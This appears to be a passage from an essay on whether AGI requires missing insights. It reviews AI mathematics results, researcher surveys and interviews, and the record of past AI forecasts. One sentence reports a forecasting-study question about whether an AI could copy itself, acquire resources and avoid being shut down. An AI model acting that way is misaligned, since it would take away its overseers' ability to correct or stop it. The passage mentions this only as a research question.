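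His claim is about what researchers understand, so it could be true even if AI systems were highly original. But if AI can produce new ideas, it might supply the missing insights itself, as the optimists expect. Evidence about AI's originality is therefore relevant to how long the obstacle he describes would last.

One objection is that AGI does not need this kind of originality. Very few people ever produce a new insight at the frontier of a field, so a system could do nearly all the cognitive work people do without producing one. This is a good reply to anyone who says AGI must be as original as Einstein, but it does not answer Benson-Tilsen, who thinks people need new ideas to build the system at all.

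### New results in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can be original comes from mathematics, because an open problem has no known answer to copy. In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by Human Progress, that the disproof has already inspired further work in mathematics and theoretical computer science. AI also solved a problem that the mathematician Will Brian published with a colleague in 2019 and had tried several times to solve without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Brian plans to write up the solution, possibly with further work prompted by the AI's ideas.

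These are selected successes, so they don't show how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were still open in August. A human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

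GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Yet by 29 October, people and AI systems working under any conditions had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which included 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Bloom had estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

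Many of the 722 manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which leave little room for error as long as the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. TNW reported in October that OpenAI had warned the others could contain mistakes. Specialists need to read those, and checking hundreds of research papers by hand is slow. The count of 722 may therefore include incorrect results. It also leaves out the problems the model tried and failed to solve, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

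Even so, the solved Erdős problems make it hard to argue that AI only repeats what it has read. Nobody knew a proof of any of them in August, so no model could have memorised one. A sceptic can still say that the proofs combine known techniques in new ways, but so does much good human mathematics. Brian also evidently found ideas worth pursuing in the AI's solution.

The results are weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen. Erdős or other mathematicians had already supplied the questions and the concepts needed to state them, and the model could use Lean to check whether it had succeeded. Lean also makes unreliability much less of a problem. A model that solves 3% of a set of hard problems is useful if a computer can discard its failed attempts.

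### Research without an automatic check

AI does worse when it has to judge the quality of its own research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on work that differs from their own. But since the agents managed the engineering, they seem to have struggled with deciding what would properly answer the question.

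Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included similar work in METR's November update. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their progress on tasks with automatic checks remained exponential.

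Anthropic's comparison of research decisions seems to be evidence against this view, since Mythos Preview did better than human researchers more than half the time. But choosing the better option may be easier than thinking of a good one.

The insights that Benson-Tilsen thinks are missing may fall between an Erdős problem and a METR test design in how easy they are to specify and check. Researchers can state at least one goal, human sample efficiency, fairly precisely and measure whether a candidate algorithm achieves it. AI could then try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work, as it does in mathematics. But each trial needs chips, as Erdil pointed out, and a good idea might show no benefit until someone combines it with another that nobody has had yet.

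## How many researchers hold each view, and why do they split?

LeCun, Karpathy and Benson-Tilsen are well known, but their prominence is weak evidence of how many researchers agree with them. The large surveys mostly cover whether present methods are enough or when AGI will arrive, so they give only indirect evidence about how many people think memory, abstraction or reliability is the hardest part.

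### Are present methods enough?

In the most quoted survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed its wider community for a report on the future of AI research, which also includes chapters by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025).

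AAAI's question covered every current approach, including those that have nothing to do with language, but Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* presented the result as a judgement on systems that predict the next word. The question also didn't ask what was missing, how hard it would be to find, or how long that would take. Researchers would have answered "unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed one modest new idea, probably within two years, or another century of neuroscience. "Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities, so someone could choose it while still giving scaling a 30% chance.

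The survey had 475 respondents, but the 76% may come from far fewer people, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. If the share who chose AGI was between those two, the 76% is out of roughly 150 to 260 people. Two-thirds of all respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

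AAAI published the results in March 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and some of the answers now look less plausible. Nearly 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to what Marcus recommends. Astra has since solved unfamiliar games without human-built symbolic machinery, although it wrote symbolic tools for itself.

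Other surveys have also found more doubt than confidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. AI safety researchers were much more inclined to agree, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.3 to 2.4 for academics and engineers.

In the most recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 published researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Cybernews offered a "might be" option and asked about current methods in general, whereas AAAI asked specifically about scaling them up, so the drop from 76% to 52% doesn't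 show that sceptics changed their minds.

The same survey shows that a belief in a missing breakthrough is a poor guide to when a researcher expects AGI. The percentages imply that 54 of the 103 respondents (52%) thought a breakthrough was necessary, and that 68 thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 must have given both answers. A few of them may have meant that the breakthrough had already happened. Still, quoting the 52% as evidence that AGI is decades away attributes to many of these researchers a view they did not express.

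### When, and according to which question?

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys on timing. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116.

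These dates are very hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, including those in nursing, law and bricklaying, every occupation should be automatable by then too, but the date given for that is 69 years later.

One explanation is that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) takes this view. It is a review from the research organisation RAND, and language models wrote most of its first draft under the researchers' direction. Employers would take time to replace their staff, but AI Impacts asked when occupations would be *automatable*, which doesn't require anyone to have automated them. The explanation works only if many respondents misread the question.

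AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

| Answers collected | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that every occupation is automatable | Gap |
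|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates moved earlier each time. The gap between them has shrunk by almost half since 2022, but it is still 56 years, more than ten times the five-year shift in the task date between the last two surveys. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may be part of it.

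Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them imagine. "Every task" may bring to mind a long list of test problems, while "every occupation" may suggest a particular nurse or a colleague whose job is hard to describe. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. 2042 is therefore a poor measure of what the field believes, and the change between surveys with the same wording is a better one.

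AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the sample, because those companies now publish less in the venues it drew names from. The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports more recent forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records on forecasting questions of all kinds.

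Headlines tend to drop that assumption, but an expert who held exactly those two median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of 80%. FRI also counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so someone could agree with the panel and still expect AI to do most office work well before 2050. Whether such panels forecast well is a separate question that depends on their record.

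### What researchers say in interviews

Interviews reach fewer people but can bring out their reasons. For *Deep Limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about what deep learning (training large neural networks) could not do. She collected 40 limitations and traced much of the disagreement to five open questions about abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models of the world, whether planning can emerge by itself, and whether a system has to intervene in the world to learn about it.

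Her interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, yet researchers still argue about all five questions. Chollet focuses on abstraction, Sutskever on generalisation, and LeCun on models and planning. These questions may have lasted because they are deep, but words such as "abstraction" are also loose enough that sceptics who haven't said beforehand what would count can keep using them after almost any result.

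The best recent interviews are in Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Participants discussed whether AI would automate AI research, which is a narrower target than AGI.

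Most of the laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to that goal through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles. Former laboratory researchers had mixed views. There were exceptions in both directions. One professor expected AI to search through the many choices that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of a field.

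Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out. Many expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought the difficulty was in validation, because a model can produce any number of ideas but somebody has to throw out the bad ones. The PhD student said this skill might be hard to train because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are enormously valuable, and a model tends to learn what is typical of its data. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to pick out the valuable ones.

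Surprisingly, people who disagreed about how AI research would develop often pointed to the same weakness. METR later found that models' designs for new AI tests were useless, which fits what these people said. They split over whether scaling and more engineering would fix the weakness, and whether progress could speed up a great deal before it was fixed.

The study cannot show how common any of these views is. Only 14% of those invited took part. Ten participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and seven had written papers on closely related subjects. Field developed the themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second person would sort the transcripts the same way. For the charts, including the one that compares views of the path by employer, the researchers had Claude classify each transcript. The study included only seven current laboratory staff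 and nine academics, so two or three different volunteers could have changed that comparison.

### Why laboratories and universities differ

Laboratory staff use models months before outsiders do, so they may know more. They had this advantage in 2026, when METR found signs of faster progress at Anthropic that were hard to see in its public models alone. But private evidence cannot explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. One former laboratory researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", but mostly described remembering past arguments against progress that had turned out to be false. An academic could have followed most of those arguments in public.

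Researchers also choose their employers. Participants at laboratories said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them, which would create a gap between laboratory and university researchers even if employers never changed anyone's mind. This selection is more visible among founders. LeCun chairs a company that exists to build world models, so his colleagues' belief in world models is hardly independent support for his own. Separating selection from influence would require asking the same researchers for their views before and after they changed jobs. Field and colleagues spoke to each person once, so their data fit both explanations.

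Financial incentives could have the same effect. Sceptical participants pointed out that laboratories answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Academics have their own incentives. A laboratory researcher said that in a university "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding, and another participant said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being called crackpots.

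The interviews were anonymous, so nobody could use them to raise money or protect a reputation. The researchers still split, which counts against deliberate exaggeration as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against a subtler effect, in which people gradually come to believe what is good for their employer, because anonymity doesn't prevent that.

Academic caution predates today's AI laboratories. AAAI traces it to the field's "winters", the slumps that followed when researchers promised too much. Before deep learning succeeded, many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed that their work was statistics. The community learned not to speculate about the future. One professor told Field and colleagues that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

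The same professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, so the culture evidently doesn't determine what each academic thinks. It hasn't stopped opinion from changing either. Between 2022 and 2023, the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed moved their estimate of when machines would do every task about 13 years earlier. Culture may help explain why many academics start out more doubtful, but they do respond to evidence.

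The same effect may also exist between countries. Participants who knew Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and one professor from China said companies there were mainly interested in profitable applications. European participants also contrasted their surroundings with Silicon Valley. Since these researchers could all read the same published results, the differences suggest that local habits of thought matter, but Field and colleagues call their evidence on this point limited and speculative.

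Another explanation is that researchers work on the obstacle they think is hardest. AAAI's questions on embodied AI show how this can distort a survey. Only 31% of respondents chose to answer them, and 74% of those said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their own work. Of those who answered, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, or about 23% of the whole sample. The views of the 69% who didn't answer are unknown.

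Some specialists may have entered robotics because they thought a body was essential to intelligence, while others may have come to think so after ten years of watching robots fail. The second group has learned something about how hard the problem is, but neither group's experience is much evidence about whether AGI requires solving it. Robotics researchers' ratings of memory as an obstacle, and memory researchers' ratings of robotics, would be better evidence because neither group would be rating its own field.

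Researchers could appear split only because they define AGI differently. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in language processing, left AGI undefined because any definition would have drawn objections. It found that 57% agreed that recent research had moved the field towards AGI in some significant way. The rest may have doubted the progress or disliked the concept.

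Field and colleagues reduced this problem by giving every participant the same definitions, and the split between employers remained. But they defined AI that automates research loosely, as any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. One participant could have pictured a good coding assistant and another a system that works continuously and comes up with its own ideas.

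The evidence suggests that a person's employer predicts their view mainly because of selection and local culture, though private knowledge and differing definitions also contribute. Agreement among colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since the laboratory may have hired them partly because they agreed.

### What would change their minds?

Sarma and colleagues divide the wider dispute into three cruxes: whether scaling and present architectures can reach AGI (capability), how quickly capabilities will then grow (takeoff), and how fast AI will transform the world outside the laboratory (diffusion). LeCun disagrees with optimists such as Amodei mainly about capability. Erdil disagrees with them about takeoff, since he expects compute and data to limit its speed. A new model that could plan perfectly would therefore answer much of LeCun's case but little of Erdil's.

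Some forecasts do seem to shift when people assume a particular test result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether progress in the next few years could compress the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. That figure must come mainly from the superforecasters, since it is below the experts' initial estimate. So a result that might arrive within a few years could more than double the sceptical group's estimate. But the experts would presumably raise theirs too, so the two groups' estimates might still differ widely.

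FRI tested more directly whether people who disagree can find such questions, using an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents study their own dispute together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median probability was 20% among the worried participants, all specialists in the subject, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly superforecasters.

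Participants discussed each other's arguments and then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close, on average, only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

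Poor communication is an unlikely cause of the gap, since each group had spent weeks on the other's arguments. Disagreements about the next few years explained little of it either, and a result that both groups already expect gives neither a reason to change its view. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen later. They disagreed largely about how long things would take, since their forecasts for the next thousand years were far closer. Over that period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the worried group gave 40%.

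This study was about catastrophe, so the 5% can't be assumed to apply to the dispute about obstacles. A forecast about 2100 depends on politics, what goals AI systems turn out to have, and how well people defend themselves. Claims about obstacles are easier to test. Patel's question about the video editor would take six months to answer, and a developer could test Sutskever's claim about generalisation within a single training cycle.

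The study gives a reason to doubt that more debate, or another year of benchmark scores, will settle the disagreement by itself. Chollet and the optimists could both take Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 as support for part of what they had said, because neither side had said in advance what a high score reached with a particular harness would mean. An adversarial collaboration on obstacles would need both sides to do that first. LeCun and Schulman, for instance, could each write down how often they expect a language model with no separate world model to complete an unfamiliar month-long project in 2028, and how far a given result would change their estimate of when AGI will arrive. If they wrote down nearly the same success rate, they would learn that they disagree about something else.

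## How have past judgements about what would be hard turned out?

For about 70 years, AI researchers have been predicting which problems would be hard, which is long enough to compare many of their judgements with what happened. They underestimated some problems and overestimated others. Some that they expected to solve in a summer or a decade took half a century. Fairly narrow programs managed other tasks that had seemed likely to stay out of reach for generations or to require general intelligence.

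### Harder than expected

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal as one of five case studies. Seventy years later, Chollet and his critics still disagree about how well machines form abstractions.

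In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They had some grounds for this, since their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 theorems from a standard work on logic. But IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until May 1997, thirty years after their deadline. The theorem came 29 years late if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra that a program settled in 1996, or 59 years late if "important" means something like the Erdős conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026.

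Simon went further in 1965, writing that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Minsky expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of creating AI within a generation. Both were wrong. (*Life* magazine also quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.)

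Computer vision proved harder than Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected. In July 1966 he planned for students to build much of a visual system over the summer, ending with a program that could name the objects in a picture. Programs did not surpass a person at sorting photographs into a thousand categories until 2015, when they made fewer mistakes than Andrej Karpathy, who had labelled 1,500 of the test images and got about 5% wrong.

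In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. People inherit excellent machinery for seeing and moving and use it without noticing, which may also be why teenagers learn to drive so quickly. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are bad at it, not necessarily because it needs much computation. An engineer who judges a task by how much effort it takes a person will therefore tend to mistake hard tasks for easy ones and easy tasks for hard ones.

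The observation has held up better than the explanation. Sight evolved at least as early as grasping, yet programs learned to recognise photographs years ago, while LeCun still complained in July 2026 that there were no domestic robots. The supply of data may explain this difference better. The internet holds billions of pictures and an enormous amount of text, but nobody has made a comparably large record of what hands feel when they pick things up.

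Predictions about self-driving cars have been wrong in both directions. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars had been driving themselves on Californian roads, with a person at the wheel in case of trouble. Later predictions were too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he became old enough to drive in four and a half years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen.

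Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Cars that can drive themselves anywhere still don't exist. Urmson knew far more about the problem than Levy and Murnane did, and he was right that the approach would work. But he misjudged how long it would take to make the cars dependable and widely available, which fits Karpathy's rule about nines of reliability.

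### Easier than expected, or less general

Simon also overestimated what a successful chess machine would show about intelligence. He, Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1958 that anyone who built one would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes be too bored to play. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. It won much later than Simon had predicted, and without the general intelligence Hofstadter had guessed it would have.

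After Deep Blue, some people moved their hopes to Go. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. It is also much harder to write a formula for judging who is winning in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. When *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, in May 2014, he suggested perhaps ten years and added that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two years after Coulom's estimate.

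Coulom's field had correctly identified the obstacle, which was that Go programs needed a better way to judge positions. AlphaGo used neural networks that learned to do this. Coulom could have given a useful answer about what the hard part was, even though his date was wrong because the solution came suddenly from another part of AI.

Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas in 2011 as a test of common sense. In one, a machine is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to identify what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque thought a machine would need to know and reason about the world to pass the test. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 language models were getting about 90%.

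Researchers then wrote thousands of similar questions and removed those that a program could answer from word associations alone. On the remaining questions, the best models of 2019 scored between 59% and 79%, compared with 94% for people. A good part of the first success therefore came from shortcuts. Later models have done much better on the harder set too, which suggests that models did gain the ability being tested, but some time after they passed the original test.

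### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Olympiad

Nobody recorded an opponent's view, with a probability attached, when these older predictions were made. Such a record does exist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are both known for their work on the risks of advanced AI and have long disagreed about how it will develop, argued about the contest in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of their bet.

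Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it was that an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was only that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, because he disliked an existing challenge's rule that the AI must be open source before the contest began. Whoever won would get credit as a forecaster.

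Christiano separately gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. He thought bronze or silver, at perhaps 20%, was much more likely than gold.

In July 2024, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal, but took up to three days on some of them. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, noted that the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of six problems on a similar American contest. But in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35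 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

His forecast about the hardest problem held, because both models failed problem 6, which was combinatorics. It had held in 2024 only because he worded it carefully. DeepMind's system solved that year's problem 6, which very few contestants managed, but that was an algebra problem. His rule picked problem 3, which was combinatorics, and the system did not solve it. He was wrong about when AI would win a gold medal, but right that it would do so before solving the hardest problems.

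Christiano had calculated beforehand how strongly each outcome would favour one forecaster over the other. He gave an AI winning gold a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so the win favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by about 1.1 to 1, or an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight, and would need seven such wins in a row, including this one, to be 99% sure that his model was better.

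Even that is probably too generous. One commenter would have changed the weights by only about 5%, because neither man seemed to have worked hard on the question, and Christiano agreed that doubling them was unreasonable as advice. Christiano called the forecast a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's 16% meant that he, too, thought a gold medal was unlikely. The result was better evidence about AI than about the two forecasters. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

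Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, described how a machine could win gold without much general ability. The five easiest problems in 2015 were mostly kinds that special-purpose solvers could handle, so a program could have scored 35 points while being unable to do the combinatorics in problem 6. Ten years later the models did score 35 and fail the combinatorics in problem 6, but they were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, not the special-purpose solvers the commenter had in mind.

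After LLMs reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it was easy to find a trend that predicted the result. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* started from the 20-minute tasks that OpenAI's o3 model completed 80% of the time. Assuming that task length doubled every three months, it extrapolated nine months ahead to 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. But the post had shortened the usual doubling time from four months to three because mathematics is easy to check. A four-month doubling time gives about 95 minutes, barely above 90. A sceptic reasonably suspected "post facto wiggling".

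### How forecasting panels have scored

Christiano was not the only capable forecaster to misjudge AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament with 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38. The table shows the average probability each group gave to AI outcomes that later occurred.

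| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were badly surprised by how fast language models improved, and the superforecasters were surprised more. If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a one-in-500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' forecasts about one in 32,000. But better language models improved all four, so it is fairer to count this as one surprise.

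The same people were too optimistic about other technology, so they were not simply people who expect little from it. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a formula that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risks.

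A more enthusiastic crowd predicted AI progress more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; an expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
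| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Faulty tests may partly explain their one clear overestimate on a benchmark. In February 2026, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed. At least 59% of these problems, or about a sixth of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

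Survey respondents who expected AGI after 2030 forecast slightly better than the rest, though the difference was small enough to be chance, so the survey doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon are better forecasters. Someone can forecast benchmarks well and still expect AGI to take decades because they think the benchmarks mean little, which is how Epoch AI describes Ege Erdil's disagreement with Eli Lifland, who helped to write *AI 2027*. The forecasters were much worse at predicting revenue and public opinion than at predicting most of the test scores.

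In 2026 FRI concluded that the median expert on its regular panel was "substantially underestimating" progress. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the forecast behind this conclusion. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

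The apparent four-year error comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The median forecast was equivalent to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one alone. The experts guessed too low, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence about their judgement in general.

The panel's spring survey further supports FRI's conclusion. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. FRI noted that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run average but slower than the recent pace. They seem to have extended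 the long-run trend even though progress had already sped up.

Superforecasters may even have been too cautious about AI that forecasts. FRI wrote in February that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test on which the two compete. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, quotes that summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* but says the full report tells a very different story. By July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That result doesn't show that AI had beaten them. FRI had also last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

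### Did experts do better than anyone else?

These panels mostly answered questions about the next few years. The best-known study of predictions about when human-level AI will arrive is *How We're Predicting AI*, by Armstrong and Sotala (2012). They took 95 dated predictions from a database going back to 1950, reduced each to a single year, and labelled 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (21) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those known to be wrong.

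The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found no column in the published data that said who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

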